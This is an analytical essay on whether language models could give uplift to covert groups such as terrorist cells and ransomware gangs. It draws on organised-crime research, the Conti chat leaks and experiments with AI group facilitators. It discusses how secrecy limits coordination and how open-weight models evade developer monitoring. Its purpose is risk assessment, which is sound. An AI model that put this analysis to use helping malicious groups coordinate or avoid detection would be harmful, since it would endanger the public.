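# Whether AI models could help malicious actors coordinate, and where that would matter

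## The question and the argument behind it

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that produce text in response to written requests, and newer ones also carry out tasks. Much of the worry about their misuse concerns a person acting alone. Suppose such a person is planning a crime and asks a chatbot for advice. The chatbot answers follow-up questions much as a human mentor would, and no one else learns of the plan. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) observes that every conversation with a human mentor would have risked exposure.

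Now take three groups in three countries. One has money, another has people with technical training, and the third controls a route across a border. None of them can carry out the plan alone. They have to find out about each other, satisfy themselves that nobody in the other groups works for the police, agree on what they want and who pays for it, and then act at the right moment. They are covert groups, meaning groups that must hide their membership or plans from the authorities, so they have to do all of this in secret. Advice as good as the lone planner received would solve little of this. Whether language models could make this kind of coordination easier, and for which harms that would matter, is an open question with a fairly definite argument behind it.

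### Coordination and cooperation

Coordination means making several parties' actions fit together, including who does what, when, and with what information. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines it more briefly as "managing dependencies between activities", so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination. Dependencies come in several types. Two activities may need the same scarce resource, which people allocate through budgets, bidding or a manager's decision. One activity may have to finish before another begins, which requires sequencing and someone to report that the first is done. Two may have to happen at the same time, which requires a schedule.

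Cooperation concerns whether the parties want to do their part. *The Two Facets of Collaboration* (Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov, 2012), a review of research on alliances between lawful businesses, distinguishes it from coordination. Cooperation fails when a partner contributes less than it promised or exploits a strong position to extract better terms. Coordination can fail even when all the partners mean well, because they leave out a crucial step, put resources in the wrong place or at the wrong time, or produce work that does not fit together. Some of the studies reviewed report that well over 50 percent of alliances fail. That figure does not separate failures of cooperation from failures of coordination, but it comes from firms that can sign contracts, sue each other and meet in public.

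Malone and Crowston define coordination more broadly, counting even competition as a way of managing dependencies. The narrower usage suits a question about software better because the two obstacles call for different help. For example, even an excellent schedule won't stop a partner who plans to take the money and disappear.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. One person can run many agents at once and have one of them divide a job among the rest. Computer scientists call this coordination too, because the pieces of the job still depend on each other, but multi-party coordination takes place among several people or groups who decide for themselves. Malone and Crowston drew this distinction for software in 1994, noting that a programmer completely controls the incentives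 of a program module, while people's motives are complex and understanding them is part of the work. Present-day agents are less obedient than those modules and sometimes refuse or misread a request. Still, an agent does not hold out for a larger share of the proceeds, and its owner does not have to worry that it has ties to the police.

### The eight tasks

Multi-party coordination consists of eight tasks.

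| Task | What the parties have to do |
|---|---|
| Finding partners | Learn who has the skills, money or access that the plan lacks |
| Vetting them | Judge whether a candidate is competent and honest, and is not an informer |
| Agreeing on aims | Settle a common goal, its limits, and each party's share of cost and gain |
| Dividing work | Break the goal into pieces and give each piece to somebody |
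| Timing | Put the pieces in order and make simultaneous ones coincide |
| Passing on know-how | Get skills and instructions to the people who need them |
| Monitoring | Check that each party has done what it undertook to do |
| Settling disputes | Resolve quarrels over money, blame or changes of plan |

Part of this list comes from organisation theory. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, argue that an organisation exists if and only if it has some solution, good or bad, to four problems: splitting its goal into tasks, allocating the tasks to members, rewarding the members, and giving them the information they need to act together. But they define an organisation as something that already has a boundary and a goal. Three groups that have never met have neither, so they must find partners, vet them and agree on aims before the four problems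 arise. Gulati and colleagues likewise treat choosing partners as a separate stage of an alliance, before its design and daily running.

Vetting, monitoring and settling disputes lie on the border between coordination and cooperation. Parties do these things because they cannot assume that the others are willing to cooperate. A model might well supply information for these tasks, for instance by noticing that a candidate's story is inconsistent or that a payment is late, but this would not give anyone a reason to keep a promise.

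### Uplift, baseline and superficial help

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with an AI model than with the best tools or helpers they would otherwise have used. These alternatives, such as search engines, messaging apps and human advisers, form the baseline. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift in much the same way, but express it as a ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and the ratio is infinite if the task was impossible without the model. Superficial help is assistance that people use, or that looks useful, but that doesn't change the outcome. If a group has a model write up its meetings, but would have met, agreed and acted in the same way without the write-ups, it has used AI for coordination but gained no uplift.

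Others use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents contradictory definitions among leading AI organisations, including OpenAI's use of the word for the change in performance from one model version to the next. The choice of baseline varies too. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, has recommended that developers judge a new model by the risk it adds to existing technology and to models already released. By that standard, a new model may add almost no risk beyond last year's model, even if both add a great deal compared with a search engine and a telephone. A developer deciding on a release has good reason to compare the new model with earlier ones, but the question of whether AI changes what covert groups can do calls for a comparison with having no model.

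### The argument in five premises

The worry rests on five premises. Kempkey and colleagues state a version of the argument for armed groups, though with low confidence. In general form it runs:

1. Some serious harms need several parties. This is false if a single actor could bring about every serious harm equally well alone.
2. Coordination is a bottleneck for these harms: the step whose improvement, within what is feasible, would raise the chance of success most. This is false if some other step, such as obtaining materials or finding willing members, offers the larger feasible gain.
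3. The hard part of coordination consists of tasks a model can do. This is false if the real obstacle is something like trust, which a model cannot supply however well it plans and writes.
4. The help exceeds what existing tools give. This is false if groups with a search engine, a messaging app and an experienced adviser do just as well.
5. The gain is not cancelled by added exposure or by better defence. This is false if using a model gives groups away as often as it helps them, or if the authorities gain as much from AI as the groups do.

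If all five premises hold for the same harm and the same sort of group, language models raise the chance that some serious harms occur. It would not be enough if a large fraud needed many people and an insurgency suffered from bad coordination, because those are different harms and different groups. The premises can also each be plausible but unlikely to all be true. Someone who gives premise 1 a probability of 80 percent, and each later premise 80 percent assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole set about 33 percent (0.8^5).

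Premise 2 claims more than it seems to, because coordination can be an obstacle without being the bottleneck. In an invented example, a plan succeeds only if the parties coordinate, which has a probability of 0.5, and obtain a rare material, which has an independent probability of 0.05. The probability of success is then 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Perfect coordination would double it to 0.05. If the parties could feasibly raise their chance of obtaining the material to 0.25, the probability of success would rise fivefold, to 0.125, so the material would be the bottleneck even though coordination is a real difficulty. Doubling the chance of a grave harm is still bad, so refuting premise 2 weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, as long as coordination remains an obstacle.

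### Three routes

AI could affect a joint undertaking by three routes, and the premises do not bear on all of them in the same way.

The most ordinary case is help inside one organisation. The members know each other and somebody is in charge, so they have already done most of the finding and vetting. A model might translate between members, draft plans, keep track of who owes what to whom, or explain a technique to a recruit. Premise 4 needs the most scrutiny here, because a functioning organisation already has people and routines for these jobs.

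Brokerage means linking parties who do not know each other, by finding partners, vouching for them or settling terms. The three groups in three countries need a broker. Premise 3 is hardest to defend for brokerage, because a human broker who vouches for a stranger risks their reputation, and it is not obvious what a model would risk.

Substitution means using AI to do the work of people whom the planner would otherwise have had to recruit and coordinate. It reduces how much coordination a plan requires without making coordination itself easier. The idea predates current chatbots. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected that systems able to take over human labour and expertise would let a wider set of actors carry out a given attack and help attackers stay anonymous. If AI agents can do the accomplices' work, a harm that once needed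 ten people may need three, or one, and premise 1 is no longer true of that harm. The argument then needs only the claim that a model can do the accomplices' work, in place of premise 3. Evidence that models judge strangers poorly would therefore greatly weaken the case for brokerage but hardly affect the case for substitution.

How far AI agents can replace human accomplices depends on their abilities, and as of December 2026 they can do long stretches of computer work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours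 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. An agent that succeeds half the time is a poor choice for a plan that allows only one attempt, but an inexpensive option when failed attempts do the plan little harm.

Agents do less well where success is a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations but its staff found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging whether someone might be an informer is a different kind of task, but it too has no automatic check on whether the model was right. Time horizons measured on software tasks also provide no evidence about work that somebody has to do in person.

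Who controls the model also matters. Most people use the leading models through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it out of the developer's sight. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

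For a covert group, this puts premises 4 and 5 in tension, because developers can monitor the use of the models that would help it most. How much capability the group loses by avoiding those models depends on the pace of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model a year behind can handle tasks about a tenth as long as the leading models can, and one four months behind can handle tasks a little under half as long.

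## Why secrecy makes coordination costly

A lawful company whose staff work badly together can hold more meetings and write more things down. A covert group can do this too, but an informer can report any meeting and the police can find any document. The need for secrecy therefore makes ordinary ways of coordinating riskier, which is the main reason to think that premise 2 is true and coordination is the bottleneck for some harms.

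### Exposure and group size

Suppose that each member of a plot has a 5 percent chance of giving it away, through an arrest, a careless remark or a change of heart, and that these chances are independent. A plot with N members stays secret only if none of them gives it away, which has a probability of 0.95^N. The chance of exposure is therefore 1 − 0.95^N, or about 14 percent for three members and 40 percent for ten.

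The number of possible links between people grows faster than the size of the group. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so three people have 3 links and ten have 45. If each link had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, the risk of exposure in a group whose members all talked to each other would be about 3 percent for three people and about 36 percent for ten.

The formula assumes that members fail independently, which describes real groups poorly because an informer may know everybody and one seized phone may hold every number. If each member's risk stays at 5 percent but members tend to fail together, the chance that at least one fails is lower than 40 percent, and in the extreme case it is only 5 percent. But a failure then brings down the whole group. The formula also holds the 5 percent fixed, although a growing group usually has to accept people it knows less well. The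 40 percent therefore illustrates how quickly risk can grow and is not an estimate for any real plot.

According to a review of network research, *Emerging Trends in Social Network Analysis of Terrorism and Counterterrorism*, the cell behind the 2002 Bali bombings was highly connected, with its field commander and logistics commander at the centre, and the capture of any member might have exposed everyone and prevented the attack.

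A group can lower its risk by using fewer links. Ten people who communicate only through a coordinator need 9 links, and at 1 percent per link their risk falls from 36 percent to about 9, but everything has to pass through one person. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, looked for the network that best balances secrecy against the flow of information. If all members are equally likely to be exposed, the best network is one of two extremes, either a star with one person at the centre or a network in which everybody talks to everybody. The star is better when outsiders are more likely to detect a communication. If exposure instead depends on a person's place in the flow of information, the best networks are less extreme, such as a ring or a wheel with some added links.

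Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006) found in *How to Organize Crime* that spreading information widely helps the members of a criminal organisation cooperate but leaves the organisation more vulnerable to the police. Either a hierarchy or a set of separate cells can be the better arrangement, depending on how these effects balance.

Criminologists call this the efficiency/security trade-off, following a 2007 paper by Carlo Morselli and colleagues. Researchers have often illustrated it by contrasting drug traffickers, who must communicate often to complete deals, with terrorists, who can wait a long time between actions and keep quiet. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2026) reports that the evidence does not consistently support a sharp divide between the two kinds of group. It adds that researchers often infer "efficiency" or "security"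 from the shape of a network, though the same shape can arise for different reasons. A comparison of four terrorist cells operating in or against Australia, also described in *Emerging Trends*, found that those that put efficiency before covertness were more successful, though four cells are too few to settle much.

Manzi and Calderoni built a computer simulation of a drug trafficking organisation over five years, based on a large police investigation in Naples. They designed some simulated organisations for efficiency, some for security and some for a mixture of both, then subjected them to waves of arrests. The efficient organisations did better when arrests were light, but the secure ones gained a survival advantage as arrests became heavier. The simulation shows that, if there is a trade-off between efficiency and security, the best amount of coordination depends on how heavy the arrests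 are. It cannot show that the trade-off exists, because the model's rules already make efficient organisations more visible.

### Why leaders keep records anyway

Leaders seldom give an instruction once and then leave everyone alone, although doing so could avoid much of this risk. *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, explains why. Leaders have to delegate, and the people they delegate to do not want exactly what they want. Some pocket money meant for operations, and some prefer more violence than the cause can bear politically. Because the work is secret, leaders cannot easily see what their people are doing, so they ask for reports, receipts and explanations. All of these can help the authorities if they find them.

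Marone (2014), reviewing the book, separates two trade-offs in it. Leaders give up security to make sure that money goes where it should, and they give up security to control which targets their members attack. Four things determine how painful this is:

- how far members' preferences differ from the leaders';
- how selective the violence has to be;
- how uncertain members are about which attacks would serve the cause;
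- how much pressure the government applies.

A small group of like-minded people with simple aims may hardly feel the dilemma at all.

A leader would find it difficult to avoid the paperwork by getting rid of unreliable members. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) uses a mathematical model to show why. A leader gives money for an attack to a middleman, who decides how much to spend on it and how much to keep. The attack may fail even if the middleman was honest, so failure is only weak evidence of theft. With an endless supply of equally good middlemen, the leader would replace each one after a failure. But if there are only two, and one is better, the leader does best, under a broad range of conditions, to use the worse one for a while after the better one fails, because the prospect of losing the work keeps the better one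 honest. This only works if both sides remember who did what. Since leaders are at high risk of death or capture, a group that wants that memory to last has a reason to write things down.

In the same article, Shapiro and Siegel give evidence that real groups behave this way, drawn from 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups from 1880 onwards. Of these, 57 described substantial problems in getting members to do what leaders wanted, and 25 mentioned record keeping that could have helped the authorities kill or capture members or disrupt their work. Memoirists have little reason to include office routine, so 25 is probably an undercount. Still, most of the memoirs do not mention such records, so they do not show that every covert group needs them.

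Documents from inside the groups provide more vivid evidence. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander wrote to a colleague, complaining that the colleague had taken 75,000 rupees for his family's air tickets, spent 40,000 and kept the rest. In October 2007 coalition forces in Iraq captured papers of al-Qaeda in Iraq's successor organisation near the town of Sinjar. Shapiro and Siegel studied 109 of them, including 44 signed pledges by fighters and 43 reports on personnel, equipment and finances. The group's rules required two signatures for each payment, one for receiving the money and one to show how the recipient had spent it. Its leaders knew that keeping such records was dangerous, and one memo told local commanders to send in their information every week and keep no copy. Yet the reports became more detailed over time. These papers are not a random sample, and the people who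 wrote them may have been unusually inclined to keep records.

Written records have helped police act against secret groups. In 1986 French police seized a large store of documents belonging to the Basque separatist group ETA, and French and Spanish police used them in a series of damaging raids. The following year, French police caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

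The Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, fits the theory badly. It reorganised into cells between 1976 and 1979 and, according to Shapiro, became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to "new organizational technology" and considers such innovations rare. Marone objects that Shapiro's book does not define this term, and asks whether the trade-offs are less rigid than Shapiro maintains. If better methods of organising can improve both security and efficiency, the trade-off depends on the methods groups have, and new tools such as language models might change it.

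### Small firms and expensive trust

Profit-seeking criminals have similar difficulties. In the 1970s, official accounts held that the Mafia controlled the major illegal markets in American cities. The economist Peter Reuter tested this in New York, using police files, confiscated records and interviews with police, prosecutors and informants. In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), he found that small enterprises, many of them marginal and short-lived, ran bookmaking, loansharking and the numbers game (an illegal lottery).

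Reuter's essay for the National Institute of Justice, *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), describes how the risk of employees informing shapes an illegal business. Employees know more about the business than anyone else, and the police will often let a minor figure go free in return for evidence against a more important one. So the owner keeps work groups small, deals directly with few people and tells each of them little. The owner can also buy loyalty with high wages, hire relatives or frighten people into silence, but all of these cost something. Even intimidation raises the wage bill, because innocent employees want compensation for the risk of being wrongly suspected. The business ends up smaller than a legal one would be and loses economies of scale. Unreliable staff are a further problem. An undercover policeman who rose quickly in a numbers business said he had stood out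 simply by turning up on time at the agreed place.

This is good evidence that secrecy limits the size of criminal groups, but weaker evidence that coordination is what limits them most. Reuter thought the lack of outside credit was possibly the most important constraint. A lender cannot inspect audited books, cannot easily seize collateral and may lose everything if the owner goes to prison. A specialist auditor for criminals would not solve this, because an auditor who knew the accounts of several businesses would be an ideal informant. Secrecy causes this problem too, but better scheduling and clearer messages would not give these businesses access to credit.

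Criminals often have to decide whether to trust people they hardly know. They cannot advertise openly or take a cheat to court. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta treats much strange criminal behaviour as signalling. Anyone can claim to be a reliable criminal, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A signal is convincing if a genuine criminal can send it and an impostor can't, or would find it much harder. Deliberate self-harm and admitting to crimes can both work this way.

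Admitting to a crime also gives the other party a hold over the person confessing. Gambetta has a chapter called "Information as Hostage", and in a *Boston Globe* interview reproduced by The Society Pages, Gambetta listed revealing bad things one has done among the behaviour that outsiders would find irrational. If two people each know something damaging about the other, both have a reason to keep their agreement, but they have also created two more pieces of evidence. Criminals can gain trust this way only by accepting more exposure, so a group faces the trade-off between secrecy and efficiency before it has done any work together.

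### What management cost Conti

The leaked internal chats of Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, are an unusually detailed record of a criminal organisation at work. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. A Ukrainian security researcher published the chats in February 2022, after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) analysed 168,624 messages from one chat server, which 463 accounts had used between June 2020 and February 2022.

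Gray and colleagues traced payments through the Bitcoin addresses in the messages. They identified $77.9 million of income and $31.2 million of expenses, including $21.9 million in salaries, or about 28 percent of income. The true share may be much lower, because the analysis firm Chainalysis put Conti's proceeds at $180 million for 2021 alone. Salaries also don't measure the cost of coordination, since most of the staff wrote and tested software, and Conti would have had to pay for that work however smoothly it ran.

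The managers' daily work is better evidence. When Gray and colleagues ranked Conti's accounts by how central they were to the conversations, the top five all belonged to managers, who controlled payments, oversaw developers and sent bulk messages with questions and reminders. Gray and colleagues concluded that the most important people in Conti appeared to be those who supervised the collective work, paid salaries and approved expenses.

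The security measures that protected Conti also made this work harder, because they removed people or broke up connections that the group needed. Conti recruited some of its programmers through ordinary job sites and did not tell them what the business was. Workers wondered why their employer had no name and paid in cryptocurrency, and managers had to give evasive answers. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that Conti repeatedly dismissed many employees as a precaution after security breaches. It also lost people to burnout and boredom, so it was always hiring. In January 2021 an international police operation took over Emotet, a network of infected computers that Conti relied on. Afterwards, KrebsOnSecurity found, everyone in the group had to choose a new nickname and password.

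Other failures at Conti had nothing to do with secrecy. Several times a week, staff begged for money to pay overdue bills for servers and internet domains. Once, somebody forgot to renew a domain, and the group probably lost control of infected computers that it could have used for extortion. Krebs judged Conti "highly effective — if also remarkably inefficient" and thought it badly needed tools for managing its workflow.

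The Conti case therefore supports part of premise 2. Coordination took up the time of the group's most important people, and mistakes cost it money. But Conti still extorted tens of millions of dollars, so poor coordination hurt the business without preventing it. Some of its problems also had ordinary solutions. Lawful companies use a calendar or accounting software to avoid unpaid bills, and Conti could have done the same without AI.

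Conti also had unusually little to fear from its local police, so it could risk keeping a payroll and a busy chat server. In late 2021 one member told colleagues that the group had been assured that a Russian investigation of them would go nowhere. This agrees with Shapiro's view that government pressure determines how severe the dilemma is, and it makes Conti limited evidence about groups that face arrest every day. Even so, Conti relied on the chat server to manage the group, and one hostile outsider was able to use it to publish almost two years of the group's business.

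### When coordination is the weakest stage

So far the evidence shows that coordination is difficult, but not that it is the bottleneck. If it were the bottleneck in a five-stage plan, coordination might succeed with probability 0.3 and each of the other four stages with probability 0.9. If all five stages are necessary and independent, the plan's chance of success is 0.9^4 × 0.3, or about 0.20. Raising one of the other stages from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase that to about 0.22, while raising coordination from 0.3 to 0.6 would increase it to about 0.39.

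When a plot's chance of success is the product of the probabilities of its stages, improving one stage multiplies that chance by the stage's new probability divided by its old one. Raising a stage from 0.9 to 1 increases the chance of success by only about 11 percent, while raising a stage from 0.3 to 1 more than triples it. The largest possible gain therefore comes from improving the least likely stage, which in the earlier invented example was obtaining a rare material. None of the studies described above estimates these probabilities for a real class of plots, so the numbers illustrate premise 2 but are not evidence for it.

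The example also leaves out exposure, which coordination can increase. In the plot with ten members, each with a 5 percent chance of giving it away, the chance of staying hidden is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If coordination succeeds with a probability of 0.3, the chance that the group both stays hidden and coordinates successfully is 0.60 × 0.3, or 0.18. Now suppose that more frequent reports raise the probability of coordination to 0.6 but double each member's risk to 10 percent. The chance of staying hidden falls to 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and the combined chance rises only to 0.21. The group would gain more if it could coordinate better without increasing its exposure.

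Other stages are probably often weaker, and one of them is motive. Shapiro and Siegel observe that few people are willing to become terrorists, even in populations that believe deeply in a cause. A group without willing members has nobody to coordinate. Materials can also be hard to get, and practical skill may take months of training that no plan can replace. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had an organisation and money but still ran into technical problems.

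Many attacks are also the work of one person. In Norway in 2011 a single attacker killed 77 people, and better coordination would have made no difference to his plan. Lone attacks don't refute premise 2, because it concerns harms that need several parties. They may even result from the problem it describes, because if recruiting an accomplice is dangerous, some people will choose a plan they can carry out alone. That danger would then be part of the reason larger plots are rare. But they could equally be rare because few people want to join one, and we can't distinguish these explanations by counting attacks.

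Research on al-Qaeda is similarly ambiguous. *Success Lethality and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda* (Helfstein and Wright, 2011) found that plots with ties to the organisation's senior leadership succeeded only 50 percent of the time, while plots by sympathisers with no direct connection to the organisation were much more likely to succeed. This is expected if contact with a distant headquarters exposes a plot, but it also suggests that people can do without the headquarters. The success rate also doesn't account for how ambitious a plot was, and difficult plots fail more often than easy ones.

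Finally, criminal groups already coordinate with ordinary phones and messaging programs. Conti ran its business on chat software, and drug traffickers traded on a large scale long before language models existed. For such groups, the value for the coordination stage may already be closer to 0.9 than to 0.3. Coordinating this way arguably still leads to arrests and limits the size of their organisations, as it did for Reuter's bookmakers, but that matters less to a group that is content to stay small than to one that wants to grow.

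Premise 2 is therefore most plausible in a fairly narrow set of cases. The plan must need several people or groups and be hard to carry out with fewer. They must already be willing, and must have the money, materials and skills between them or be able to get them easily. The authorities must be pressing hard enough to make ordinary communication dangerous, which was much less true of Conti than of ETA. The premise is more plausible if the members want different things, or if an attack on the wrong target would damage the cause, because leaders then need more control. There must also be a feasible way to coordinate better without a proportionate increase in the group's exposure. Where these conditions are absent, better coordination may still make a group more productive, as it would have made Conti, but the group would gain more from improving some other stage.

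## Which parts of coordination a language model can do

Premise 3 is that the hard part of coordination consists of tasks a model can do. Researchers can't run controlled experiments on real conspirators, but they have run several on lawful groups, comparing the results of groups given a model with those of groups without one. These experiments show what a model adds when members don't need to keep their work secret.

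The eight tasks of coordination fall into three kinds, according to what a helper has to supply.

| Kind | Tasks | What a helper has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Handling information | Dividing work, timing, passing on know-how | Accurate text at the right moment, such as a translation, a summary, a schedule or a list of who does what |
| Bargaining | Agreeing on aims, settling disputes | Terms that every party accepts |
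| Relationships | Finding partners, vetting them, monitoring | A reason to believe a stranger and to expect partners to keep their promises |

This sorting is rough, because finding partners and monitoring them both involve some information handling. But the harder part of each comes later, when someone has to vouch for a candidate or deal with a partner who has broken a promise.

A model can also improve a group's output without improving its coordination, for example by helping each member write better reports. So when an experiment finds that a group did better with a model, it matters whether the gain came from better coordination or better individual work.

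### Gains from individual work

The best-known field experiment took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reported on 776 professionals, and its 2026 journal version covers 791. The participants spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. Random assignment decided who worked alone, who worked in a pair, and who had a tool built on the model GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing how anyone had worked.

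Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). The model therefore added 0.37 to individuals' scores and only about 0.15 to pairs' scores (0.39 − 0.24), and the gain for pairs was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). If the model had helped partners coordinate, one would expect pairs to gain more than individuals. The estimates are too imprecise to show that pairs gained less, but they give no sign of a coordination benefit.

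According to the journal version, the improvement came from better ideas. Each individual or pair listed five ideas and chose one to develop. AI raised the average quality of the ideas, but participants with AI picked their own best idea roughly 37 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI. The model did not improve this choice, which requires two partners to combine their judgement.

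Without AI, the pairs' proposals tended to be either technical or commercial, probably depending on which partner dominated. With AI, they were more evenly spread. This could mean that AI helped the partners coordinate, but it had the same effect on people working alone, whose proposals stopped reflecting their professional background. A model that supplies whatever expertise a person lacks would explain both results.

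In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people either a human partner or an AI agent, and asked each team to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could chat, edit text and choose images as a human partner could, but it could not submit an advertisement. People with an AI partner each submitted 50 percent more advertisements than people with a human partner, but their teams submitted about a quarter fewer, because both members of a human pair could submit. Raters preferred the text from teams with AI and the images from human pairs. Ju and Aral ran some of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared almost five million times, and those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

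Nobody in this experiment worked alone, so it cannot show how much of the gain per worker came from the agent's help and how much from not having to deal with a colleague. The messages suggest that not having to deal with a colleague made a substantial difference. Human pairs devoted a larger share of their messages to rapport and feelings than human-AI pairs did. Such messages were associated with higher output in human pairs, but with lower output when the partner was an AI. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people have to maintain a working relationship with a person but not with a machine. If so, the agent replaced a partner and also removed the need to coordinate with one.

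### The hidden-profile task

A hidden-profile task separates coordination from individual work more cleanly. The experimenter divides the facts about several options among the members of a group so that they can identify the best option only by pooling what they know. A facilitator that has not seen the facts cannot supply the answer, so any improvement it brings must come from how the members share and combine their knowledge.

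In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave such a task to 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Counting +1 for each favourable fact and −1 for each unfavourable one, the best city was Eldoron with 6, followed by Myloria with 2 and Cragnio with 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and from those Myloria looked best, with 3 to Eldoron's 1 or 2. Some groups had no help, some saw a short reminder to share information, and others had a facilitator, either another volunteer or GPT-4o.

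Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, while human facilitators made no significant difference. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39 percent of the groups without help. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, for example to point out that the group had not heard from them. Human facilitators did so in 25 percent of theirs.

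The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Of the unassisted groups, 31 percent chose Eldoron, compared with 23 percent of the groups with GPT-4o, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet in 63 percent of the GPT-4o groups, a simple count of the facts members mentioned favoured Eldoron. Much of the failure therefore came after members had shared their facts. The groups' choices followed the facts about Myloria, the early favourite, more closely than the facts about the other cities.

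A newer experiment, reported by Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had a better result. Participants in 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. In 46 groups, a facilitator running on GPT-5 wrote to all three members. In another 46, each member had a private facilitator, and the remaining 46 had no help. The facilitator could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. Without help, 15 groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 groups with each type of facilitator.

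| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Members' views at the start | All had facts favouring the same wrong city | Members' facts favoured different candidates |
| When the model wrote | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When it rated a message as likely to help |
| Instructed to challenge early agreement | No | Yes |
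| A group counted as correct if | A majority chose the best option | All three members chose it |
| Correct without help | 31% | 33% |
| Correct with the model | 23% | 57% |

Any of these differences could explain why only one of the experiments found better decisions. GPT-5 is the stronger model, but its groups also had an easier task, because their members did not all initially lean towards the same wrong answer. The instruction to challenge early agreement addresses the reason the groups choosing a city failed. The stricter definition of success also matters. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from winning over a last dissenter where the majority was already right. That is still coordination, since a group that has to act together needs everyone to accept the plan, but it is different from helping the group learn more.

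The size of the effect is also uncertain. A facilitator multiplied the odds of a correct choice by an estimated 2.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 6.28. The comparison was with no facilitator, and neither experiment tested a trained human facilitator.

Even so, this is the best evidence for premise 3. A model that did not know the answer helped groups reach it, so the gain came from coordination. This evidence covers only part of the work of handling information. Models can translate a message or draft a timetable, but neither experiment measured how much this helps a group, and neither had a model assign work to people.

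### Bargaining

In bargaining, the parties want different things, whereas in a hidden-profile task they share a goal and have to find out which option meets it. The best-known study of AI as a mediator, published by Tessler and colleagues in 2024, tested the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group can endorse. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one model writes candidate statements and another predicts how far the participants will endorse them. The participants then criticise the result, and the system revises it. More than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that the system outperformed human mediators in preference ratings across a large British study.

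Preferring a statement doesn't commit anyone to anything. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the "common ground" the system looks for consists of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. Partners in a joint venture, however, have to accept terms that will cost them money or put them at risk. People may also prefer a statement partly because it is better drafted, which is useful to a group but a smaller achievement than resolving a disagreement.

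*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities after five-minute discussions. The larger experiment, with 225 groups, compared two styles of AI facilitator with no facilitator. Neither style significantly increased agreement, but the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after the first round's discussion, which left little room for improvement.

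The participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many praised it for including everyone, although it did not make their shares of the conversation more equal. The help was superficial as measured by agreement, but the facilitators did change what the groups decided. Groups with one particular facilitator gave a women's rights charity 5.5 percentage points less of the money than groups without a facilitator did. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals look more acceptable by repeating them in summaries.

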